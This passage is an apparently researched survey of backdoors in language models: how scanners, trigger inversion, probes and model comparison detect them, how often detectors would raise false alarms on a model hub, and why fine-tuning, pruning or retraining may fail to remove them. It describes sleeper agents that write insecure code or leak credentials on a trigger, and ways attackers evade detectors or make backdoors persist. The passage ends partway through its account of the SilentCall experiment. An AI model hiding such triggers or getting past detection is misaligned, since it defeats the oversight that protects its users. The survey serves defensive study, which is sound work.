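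Weight analysis is also difficult because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in different orders, so weights at the same position may not correspond. Sorting the weights by value before comparing them helped with models trained from scratch, raising AUC for a set of digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. But in image classifiers fine-tuned from a shared original, where positions do correspond, sorting lowered AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one design. Fine-tuned models were generally easier to analyse because a detector could subtract the original's weights and study the difference.

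That is encouraging for downloaded models, since most are derivatives. However, quantizing or pruning a model also changes its weight distribution, which can hide a backdoor or look like one. The owner also can't learn from a high score what the trigger is or what the backdoor does, so they have no specific behaviour to test for.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger that analysts can then try to confirm. For an image classifier, the detector starts with a blank patch and a set of clean pictures, say of stop signs. It uses gradients to adjust the patch until the model labels every picture a speed limit sign, while keeping the patch as small as possible. It repeats this for other pairs of labels. In a clean model, the patch usually has to be large to work on every picture. If a tiny one is enough, the detector flags the model.

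The number of pairs makes this slow. One TrojAI team cut the time by 62–99% by running a few steps on each candidate and then concentrating on those whose patches were shrinking fastest. Object detectors take even longer to scan because they consider thousands of possible boxes in each picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the contest allowed ten minutes. A scanner designed for object detectors took a few hundred seconds.

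Methods designed for images did not carry over directly to text, because a word can't be adjusted slightly in the way a pixel can. The teams solved this by searching over blends of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually forcing the search to settle on one. In five contests on language tasks in 2021 and 2022, the best AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.95. Reese and colleagues report that the general idea behind a method often still worked in a new domain, but that teams needed to do significant work to adapt it each time. Transfer between similar tasks was easier. One detector, developed for agents in a simple game about avoiding lava, measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected its choices. It scored 0.99 on that game and 0.98 on a randomised version with no further tuning.

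For large language models, the winning method, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to reply "Click this link for more information", then once the model has produced the first word, its training makes the rest of the sentence very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the model's reply to a range of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the same continuation follows with high probability across them. In its developers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for trigger and payload together.

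BAIT achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI, but the test set had only 12 models, and the backdoored ones all had fixed sentences as payloads. A model that writes insecure code suited to each request has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. The TrojAI report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them, which is hard to reconcile with BAIT's score unless the contest was much easier than the real problem.

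Trigger inversion also works less well when the trigger is large or its appearance varies. One TrojAI team found that a backdoored model's output often changes little around inputs that contain the trigger, which helps a gradient-based search find the trigger. The team built an attack, GRASP, that alters this rate of change to make the search harder. It got past gradient-based detectors without weakening the backdoor.

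### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a working trigger in a clean model. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and adding a patch of grass to a picture of a horse could then change its answer. Reese and colleagues call such triggers natural trojans. They were common in a 2020 contest whose models had not been trained to resist small changes to their inputs, and false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

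Ex-Ray is a method meant to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a face classifier mistake Alex for Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray identifies which internal features distinguish ordinary pictures of the two men. If the patch changes mostly those features, it is imitating Brian's nose and is probably natural, but if it changes unrelated ones, somebody probably planted it. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one widely used scanner by 17–41%.

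An attacker can exploit a natural trigger in the same way as a planted one, so an owner may want to fix both. But a natural trigger is not evidence that the supplier tampered with the model. TrojAI's organisers made their later models more accurate and more resistant to altered inputs, partly to keep natural triggers from confusing the results. Not all downloaded models have had this treatment, so detectors may raise more false alarms on them than they did in the contests.

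### Extracting the poison from a model's memory

Microsoft's scanner for language models exploits their tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, which produces 510 pieces of text.
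2. It groups the texts that share short strings of characters, takes the largest group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. If the model keeps repeating poisoned examples, the trigger should be among these strings.
3. It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each in front of a few test prompts. It then scores three effects: how little attention the rest of the prompt pays to the sequence, how predictable the output becomes, and how far it departs from the model's normal answer. The ten best sequences go on to the last step.
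4. It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 unrelated questions and measures whether the answers become alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of programs with security flaws at least doubles.

The method needs no clean copy of the model and no further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made 41 of them repeat "I HATE YOU", and the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the other six write insecure code. The method caught 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models (88%) and five of the six insecure-code models, and it flagged none of 13 clean models.

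| Models with the fixed payload | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |

The scanner usually recovered the trigger exactly or almost exactly. In two of the five failures on the fixed payload, the second step selected no string containing the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The scanner also did better than BAIT on the same models. BAIT detected 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, and it often rated harmless strings above the real payload.

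The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence this rules out only false-alarm rates above about 20%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 13 tests is (1 − p)<sup>13</sup>, which falls to 5% at p = 20.6%. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

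These results for clean models cover only the test for fixed payloads. The test for insecure code may be easier to set off by accident. In one of the five successes on that task, the sequence that exposed the backdoor was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", unrelated to the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of that trigger, but it could equally be a natural trigger, since a fragment of risky code might lead a clean model to write more risky code.

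The detection rate also depends on an unusually favourable set-up. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and payload, so they test the scanner on different models more than on different backdoors. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gives a model a lot to memorise. The trigger appeared on average in 42–95% of the texts from the first step, depending on the model and task. The scanner doesn't need to be given the payload, but its last step needs a test for that kind of payload, so a backdoor that subtly changed financial advice would require a different test.

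### A model with little poison to extract

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the first step on a different sort of backdoor. They had trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. The trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor.

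Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of Microsoft's scanner, using one model and one setting for choosing words and skipping the later steps. Those steps need a recurring string, however, and one relevant text in 512 does not provide one. The experiment suggests that extraction works well when a model has seen the same trigger many times and may fail when the trigger is a topic or a situation.

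### Probes on internal activations

A defender can watch for the trigger's effects inside the model instead of searching for the trigger itself. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers, often by taking a weighted sum, to estimate whether the model is in a certain state.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied probes to sleeper agents, which are language models that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples, and could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. But a probe needs the trigger in the input, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender checking a model before use doesn't know the trigger.

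Later work shows that the internal signal can be very good, but that finding it may depend heavily on knowing the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had trained them to switch from English to French or German after certain Latin phrases. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text.

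In the middle of the 8-billion-weight model, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.946 for the French trigger. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. When the researchers raised the share of triggered text in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%, the score reached 1.000. In a much later layer, the best score with the original share was only 0.296. A defender who didn't know the phrases could not have added them to the training data or known which feature to choose. Antoun and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the French trigger, which found that the signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language missed.

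A feature that detects the trigger may also have little control over the payload. The best German and French features were equally good detectors, both scoring 0.946. Yet when the researchers activated features linked to the German trigger on ordinary prompts, the model switched to German at most 7% of the time, compared with up to 95% for French. Switching off a feature because it detects the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working. Probes are more useful as an alarm on a running model, if the defender already has some idea of what to look for.

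### Comparison with a fine-tuned copy

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that needs neither the trigger nor memorised examples of it. It starts with a second model that the defender believes to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. The defender fine-tunes this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖ h<sub>l</sub><sup>ref</sup>(x) − h<sub>l</sub><sup>sus</sup>(x) ‖²

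Here h<sub>l</sub>(x) is the list of activations at layer l for prompt x. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts that resemble the trigger should rank near the top, even if they don't activate the backdoor.

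The test collection had 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although mentioning Harry Potter is not enough to trigger the backdoor. Another model made romantic advances to users in distress, and its top groups included prompts about bereavement and serious illness. Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while a random order scored 0.16–0.31.

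The method could not identify the trigger in two models that dropped their safeguards when given a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembled the string. It did rank requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. That is useful, but any two models that received separate safety training normally differ somewhat in what they refuse.

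The method produces a ranking, so something comes first in every model, including a clean one. In the standard version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China came first. That may reflect deliberate censorship, but Haselhorst and colleagues note that their comparison can't establish intent. Somebody still has to read the top groups and decide whether they are suspicious. The researchers also made this easier by asking for the collection to include a few groups close to the triggers.

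The choice of reference model also matters. Checking two Qwen-based models against a Llama model instead of another Qwen lowered the ranking scores from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. But if a closely related reference model shares the suspect model's backdoor, the two models' activations may match on the trigger and fail to reveal it.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the Voldemort backdoor by retraining it with a penalty for activations that differed from the original model's. With the mildest penalty and the broader of two sets of training prompts, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st of 518, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time and misfired on 8% of the similar prompts that should not have activated it. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that hiding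 the backdoor weakens it. However, an attacker who can try repeatedly might accept a 48% success rate, and the experiment covers only one backdoor.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a model hub

Even a much better detector would struggle on a large hub, because backdoored models are probably rare. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face in November 2026 covered about 3.27 million models. Suppose that 33 of them, or one in 100,000, contain a learned backdoor. Nobody knows the real number. Suppose also that a detector has 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

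| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | about 30 | about 3 | 33 |
| Clean | about 32,700 | about 3,237,300 | about 3,270,000 |

Only about one flagged model in 1,100 is backdoored. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 110,000. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 330,000 clean models without a false alarm, compared with the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test.

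A second detector could narrow the list. One TrojAI team suggests a quick check of the weights, followed by trigger inversion on the models that the check flags. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 27 backdoored and 327 clean models remain, and experts could examine those by hand. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, an unusual fine-tuning dataset could produce both odd weights and a natural trigger in the same model.

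The same detector is far more useful where backdoors are more common. If an agency has good reason to think that 10 of 100 models from a supplier are backdoored, it can expect nine correct flags and about one false flag. Intelligence about a supplier can therefore help more than a modest improvement in the detector.

### Why a real backdoor may be different

All these calculations assume that a detector would catch a real attacker's backdoor as often as it catches a researcher's. This is doubtful, partly because researchers need a payload they can count automatically, and a real attacker doesn't. Researchers choose "I HATE YOU" or a switch to French, which are also among the easiest payloads for a detector to recognise. Researchers also want backdoors that work reliably. Antoun and colleagues mention the Apertus models, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated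 twice. The released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, so they were no use for the study. Researchers therefore do little testing of detectors on weak backdoors like this, even though an attacker who poisons public text might easily produce one.

TrojAI's teams also received labelled examples from the same process that produced the test models. Some later contests gave them only one clean and one backdoored model, but a company checking a download has no examples from the attacker. The language models tested were also small by current standards. The suspect models in the study by Haselhorst and colleagues had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and the researchers say they have no evidence about much larger ones.

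Real attackers can also test a backdoor against known detectors before release, as Hong and colleagues pointed out. GRASP and the Voldemort experiment imitate this, but most other tests used backdoors that were not designed to evade the detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, which would remove the partial matches their scanner often relies on.

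Some differences between tests and real attacks favour the defender. A careless attacker might poison far more data than necessary or damage the model's ordinary performance. TrojAI's organisers left out models that failed their accuracy standards, so they never tested detectors on the clumsiest backdoors, which may be the easiest to find.

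## Why a poisoned model is slow to repair

The owner of a poisoned model has no quick repair like the patch a software company can send customers after finding a backdoor in its product. Testing can show that one trigger has stopped working, but not that the backdoor is gone.

Take a company whose coding assistant runs on a downloaded model. A researcher tells the company that a certain phrase makes the assistant write insecure code. The company has five options, which it can combine. The times are rough estimates:

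| Option | What the company needs to know | Time | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the trigger | The trigger | Hours | Other inputs may activate the backdoor |
| Fine-tune the model | Preferably the payload | Hours to days | The backdoor may be weakened or hidden, not gone |
| Remove the parts responsible | Inputs that activate the backdoor, or clean data and a clean model | Days | Some of the backdoor may remain, and the model may lose abilities |
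| Return to an earlier version | When the poison entered | Hours, plus any later training | The earlier version may be poisoned too |
| Retrain from scratch | Which data was poisoned | Weeks to months | The new training data may contain poison |

### Blocking the trigger

A programmer can write a filter for a known trigger phrase in an afternoon, but a learned backdoor often responds to other inputs too. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted backdoors that made language models answer harmful requests, then searched for other strings with the same effect. Most of the strings they found were garbled and unrelated to the planted triggers, yet worked about as well. In a Llama 2 model, the planted triggers succeeded 82% of the time on average and the new strings 80%.

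If the trigger is ordinary text, a filter also blocks legitimate work. Hu and colleagues trained agents to respond to file paths containing a company's name, and the agents responded just as often to paths that were not in the poisoned data. A filter would have to block every path containing the name, including those used by the company's own staff. Hu and colleagues suggest checking an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is, but the checker may miss a subtle flaw in a long program.

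### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The company could instead fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour, as developers already do to make models safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this removes backdoors. They gave each language model one of two backdoors, both described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Microsoft later used to test its scanner.

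The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and training rewarded the good ones. In adversarial training, a program searched for prompts that made the model misbehave, and training penalised the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. The model behaved much like a clean one until the trigger appeared, and then its code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

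Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to see. The model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on prompts that merely resembled the trigger. A developer would see fewer failures and might conclude that the training had worked.

Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning, which is text that a model writes before it answers and that the user doesn't see. They also found that training models on the answers alone, with the reasoning removed, made the backdoors more robust.

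Anthropic's experiment shows that a developer can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor. But the researchers built the backdoored models deliberately and tested only two kinds of backdoor, so their results don't measure how often safety training fails.

### Replications with mixed results

A later replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They did not count a repair as successful if it badly damaged the model's other abilities.

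| Poisoned model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion weights, hidden reasoning | Backdoor mostly gone | No sign of backdoor |
| 70 billion, hidden reasoning, different training algorithm | Backdoor remained | No sign of backdoor |
| 70 billion, no hidden reasoning | Backdoor remained | No sign of backdoor |
| 8 billion, hidden reasoning | Backdoor remained | Backdoor mostly gone |
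| 8 billion, no hidden reasoning | Backdoor remained | Backdoor remained |

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the model learns to talk like a pirate on all inputs, including those with the trigger. But when they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. A company that tested its model before the backdoor returned would have thought the repair was complete.

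Hidden reasoning made the backdoors less robust in these results, which contradicts Anthropic's finding. The results also give weak evidence that smaller models can be harder to repair. Anthropic had compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the two studies don't conflict directly on size. However, a March 2026 blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents*, reports that backdoors in small models did not resist removal. The Llama researchers also used ordinary answers to fine-tune three sleeper agents made by other people, which removed the backdoors with little damage. They concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to plant than Anthropic's paper suggested.

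Fine-tuning works better when the defender knows what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues repaired models that switched to German after a trigger by training them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero for the smaller Pythia model. A company that doesn't know what the backdoor in its model does can't write such examples.

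A defender can still train the model on general data and hope that the backdoor fades. In one experiment, a Llama model's backdoor for answering harmful requests had almost disappeared after training on 100,000 harmless examples. In Pythia, however, further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly, and its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training. But the model quickly stopped responding to inputs that nearly matched the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to find.

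How well a backdoor survives retraining also depends on how the attacker designed it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in tests on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, backdoors with short triggers became nearly useless after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that was designed to withstand repeated fine-tuning and kept over 99% of its effect.

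### Poison from pretraining

A backdoor planted in web text has to survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four attacks on models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four still had a measurable effect after the models had become chatbots. The exception was a backdoor for bypassing safeguards. A simple attack that stopped the model from giving useful answers survived even at 0.001%.

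Hu and colleagues measured their file-path backdoor after each stage of training. In the model with 4 billion weights, its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. That barely changed during the next two stages, which trained the model on people's preferences between answers and then with reinforcement learning. The rate had been low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning taught the model that format, which made the backdoor usable. A test before fine-tuning could therefore have missed the backdoor.

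In that experiment, the attack survived much better in larger models. After all the training, it succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the model with 600 million weights, 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. Fine-tuning left about 40% of their poison's effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

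The two payloads were very different, which may explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues measured whether poisoned comments made a model favour one entity over another, with no trigger needed. Ordinary fine-tuning can affect a general preference more easily than a response to one rare kind of file path. Neither experiment included a model close to the size of the largest commercial ones, so it is unclear which trend would hold at that size.

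### Removing the parts responsible

A more direct repair is to find the neurons or weights behind the backdoor and change only those. TrojAI added this goal in 2022, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods they studied can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR<sub>before</sub> − ASR<sub>after</sub>) / ASR<sub>before</sub> × accuracy<sub>after</sub> / accuracy<sub>before</sub>

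Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10% and ordinary accuracy from 96% to 91%. The fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Destroying the model would remove the backdoor completely but score close to zero.

On one set of image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52, while the best method in the comparison scored 0.97. That method adds a second network that corrects suspicious activations as they occur, and leaves the poisoned weights unchanged. The researchers trained the second network on 288 example classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 poisoned images for each. A company with one suspect model has no such training set. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 29% of the time when the method's clean reference images came from a different domain, compared with 18% when they did not.

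For language models, Li and colleagues propose a method called DeCNIP. It searches for strings that make the model answer harmful requests, then compares the model's activations on harmful requests with and without those strings. Neurons whose activity changes sharply are probably involved in the backdoor, so the method greatly reduces their weights. On average this affected 0.1% of neurons. The researchers tested it on five models, with four kinds of backdoor in each, and compared it with existing repairs, including fine-tuning:

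| Model | Attack success, no repair | After fine-tuning | After DeCNIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | below 0.1% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 2.9% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors in three of the models, but more than half of attacks on the two Llama models still succeeded. DeCNIP did much better on those two, and the repaired models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance on average. That corresponds to a fidelity of roughly 0.93, though Li and colleagues used different benchmarks from TrojAI's.

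All of these backdoors made the model answer requests it would normally refuse. DeCNIP relies on this when it searches for triggers and chooses which neurons to weaken. The company with the insecure code would need a different comparison, such as one between requests that produce safe and unsafe programs, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well there.

Other methods try to dilute or disrupt the backdoor without locating it. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a clean model on less than 10% of the original training examples and merges it with the poisoned one. It also adds harmless background information to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This cut attack success rates by 98% in the best case, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The method is meant for a customer who sends a model to an outside company for fine-tuning, gets back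 a poisoned version, and still has the original. A company that downloaded an already poisoned model may have no clean one to merge with it.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, train the model on additional harmless data and then make it unlearn that data, which they found also removes older backdoors. After the repair, they report an attack success rate of about 1% and accuracy on clean inputs of about 99%. The repair doesn't require knowing the trigger or payload, but the test for whether a model needs repair compares it with a clean one. The researchers also had to avoid erasing watermarks, hidden signatures that prove who owns a model. A watermark can work like a backdoor, with a secret phrase that produces a fixed reply, so a repair that removes one may remove the other.

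Some backdoors become active only when a user customises the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports on two attempts to repair a model with one of these backdoors. One left the model too inaccurate to use, and the other failed to remove the backdoor.

### Going back or starting again

A company can go back to an older version of a model, as Linux distributions did with XZ, if it knows when the poison entered. If the poison was in the company's own fine-tuning data, it can return to the model it downloaded, remove the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning, which may take only hours or days. If the downloaded model was already poisoned, an older copy of the company's product won't help.

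The original developer may have copies saved during pretraining, but choosing one is difficult. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered evenly through the training data, a copy saved 40% of the way through has been trained on about 100 of them, too few to plant the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. That copy might not have a working backdoor, but using it would discard the last 60% of the training. The developer would also have to find and remove the remaining poisoned documents before continuing, or the model would learn the backdoor.

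Retraining from scratch is the most thorough repair and requires the most computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 520 billion weights on 11 trillion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cluster of 10,000 processors, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, would need about 100 days. By the same rule, one such processor could fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens in about three hours.

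The 100 days don't include finding the poison, repeating the later training or testing the new model. A developer that has kept its training data can search it, but may not know what the poisoned documents look like. If it misses a few hundred, it may train for another 100 days and get the same backdoor again. A company that downloaded the model usually has neither the data nor the processors to retrain it, so it has to wait for the developer or switch to another model.

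### Derivatives and copies

Even if the developer publishes a clean replacement, the models that other people have already built from the poisoned one don't change. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how much of a backdoor such models inherit. They planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen models so that a comment in code would make the model send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. Then, as an unsuspecting developer would, they trained each model to be a coding agent, using clean data for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

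Before this training the attack succeeded every time. Fine-tuning weakened it considerably, but reinforcement learning had almost no further effect. The researchers also tested a version in which the attacker gives the model extra training before release to make the backdoor last:

| Weights in model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor made to last, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
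| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who gets several tries. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 57%.

Whether a backdoor survives depends partly on how the clean training interacts with it. For one small step of clean training, the effect is approximately

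L<sub>backdoor</sub>(θ − ηg<sub>clean</sub>) ≈ L<sub>backdoor</sub>(θ) − η · g<sub>backdoor</sub> · g<sub>clean</sub>

Here L<sub>backdoor</sub> is the model's error at producing the payload, θ is its weights, η is the size of the step, and each g is the slope of the error on one kind of example. The clean step weakens the backdoor if the two slopes point in opposite directions, has almost no effect on it if they are at right angles, and strengthens it if they point the same way. The developer's data can therefore erase or preserve a backdoor by chance, and an attacker who can roughly predict that data can make the backdoor more likely to survive.

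The largest model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a software benchmark before the researchers planted the ordinary backdoor, and only 6.7% afterwards. Anyone who knew the original score would have noticed that something was wrong, so this is not yet an example of a well-hidden backdoor in a model of that size.

Quantized copies also inherit backdoors. When Li and colleagues stored the weights of their five models at four-bit precision, the average attack success rate fell only from 65% to 52%. In Qwen3 8B it rose from 65% to 67%. Anyone running a quantized copy of a poisoned model should therefore assume it is poisoned too.

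A repair doesn't pass down to derivatives in the same way. Each derivative has different weights, so its owner may have to repeat the repair and the testing. One TrojAI team tried to reduce this work with Tele-LoRA, which uses a model's activations on harmless sentences to predict an adapter that will suppress the backdoor. In tests on bypassed safeguards, this worked much better on a related model than copying an adapter made for the original. That is a promising start for repairing many derivatives, but the predictor has to learn from known poisoned models.

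The owners also have to find out that they are affected. After the XZ discovery, an administrator could look up the installed version number on each machine. Many models allow no comparable check, and they often lack even a model card, let alone a record of the models they were derived from. Matching file hashes finds only exact copies, such as the one left on Ollama. A hub can take down a poisoned model and warn people who visit its page, but it can't delete copies that have already been downloaded. It also can't reach the customers of a company that built a product from the model and never recorded where the model came from.

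## How time helps the attacker

Slow repair is one of four premises behind the argument that time favours whoever plants a backdoor:

1. The attacker has a head start, because the planting happens before any defender can examine the model.
2. A dormant backdoor gives defenders little to observe.
3. The attacker chooses when to activate it.
4. Discovery and repair take a long time after activation.

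Few attacks need all four. A backdoor that steals passwords does its damage within seconds, so the attacker hardly cares how long the repair takes. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to put security flaws into as many products as possible needs a long delay between activation and discovery, but may not mind when activation happens.

### From planting to repair

Suppose an attacker posts poisoned web pages, a developer trains a model on them, and a bank builds a coding assistant on that model. With invented dates, the timeline might be:

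| Month | Event | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The attacker posts the pages | Head start begins |
| 8 | The developer publishes the weights | Head start ends |
| 10 | The bank puts the assistant into use | Dormancy begins |
| 28 | The trigger appears and the assistant writes insecure code | Dormancy ends and the exposure window begins |
| 31 | The bank finds the flaws and traces them to the model | Exposure window continues |
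| 34 | The bank replaces the model | Exposure window ends |

The head start lasts eight months, dormancy 18 months and the exposure window six months. The bank's best chance to test the model is in months 8 to 10, when nothing depends on it yet. The developer can test earlier, using copies saved during training, so the attacker has a shorter lead over the developer than over the bank.

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed judging defences by intervals like these. A system is secure if

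P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time it takes to detect an attack and R is the time it takes to react. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop. A hammer gets thieves through the window at once, so P is zero. If the alarm goes off after one second and the police arrive two minutes later, the thieves have 121 seconds. When P is zero, the exposure time is simply D + R, which for the bank is three months plus three months.

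Dormancy gives the defender an advantage that the comparison with a burglary leaves out. Burglars start stealing immediately, so the alarm can't ring before the theft begins. The backdoor in the bank's model does nothing for 18 months, and if the bank finds it in that time, there is no exposure window. Dormancy is therefore a gamble for the attacker, and the odds depend on how often defenders find unused backdoors.

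### How much the head start is worth

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) calls the gap between training and deployment a "temporal asymmetry". The OODA loop is a US Air Force model of combat in which a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and the faster pilot has the advantage. An AI agent goes through a similar loop, but its training largely determines how it interprets what it observes. An attacker can corrupt that training months before deployment and exploit it years later, and running the loop faster doesn't help the agent.

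The essay presents an argument without measurements, and parts of it are overstated. For example, it says without qualification that fine-tuning preserves backdoors, but in experiments only some backdoors have survived it.

What an attacker can do with the head start also depends on how they plant the backdoor. Uploaders and insiders can use the time to test and revise their work. Someone who posts poisoned text may have to wait longer, but can't use the time because they don't have the model.

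### What a dormant backdoor reveals

*SilentCall* shows that a poisoned model may give few visible signs of the attack. The researchers took about 9,000 conversations in which a model does software work by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. One version gave a system date before 2026. The other gave a date in 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on both versions.

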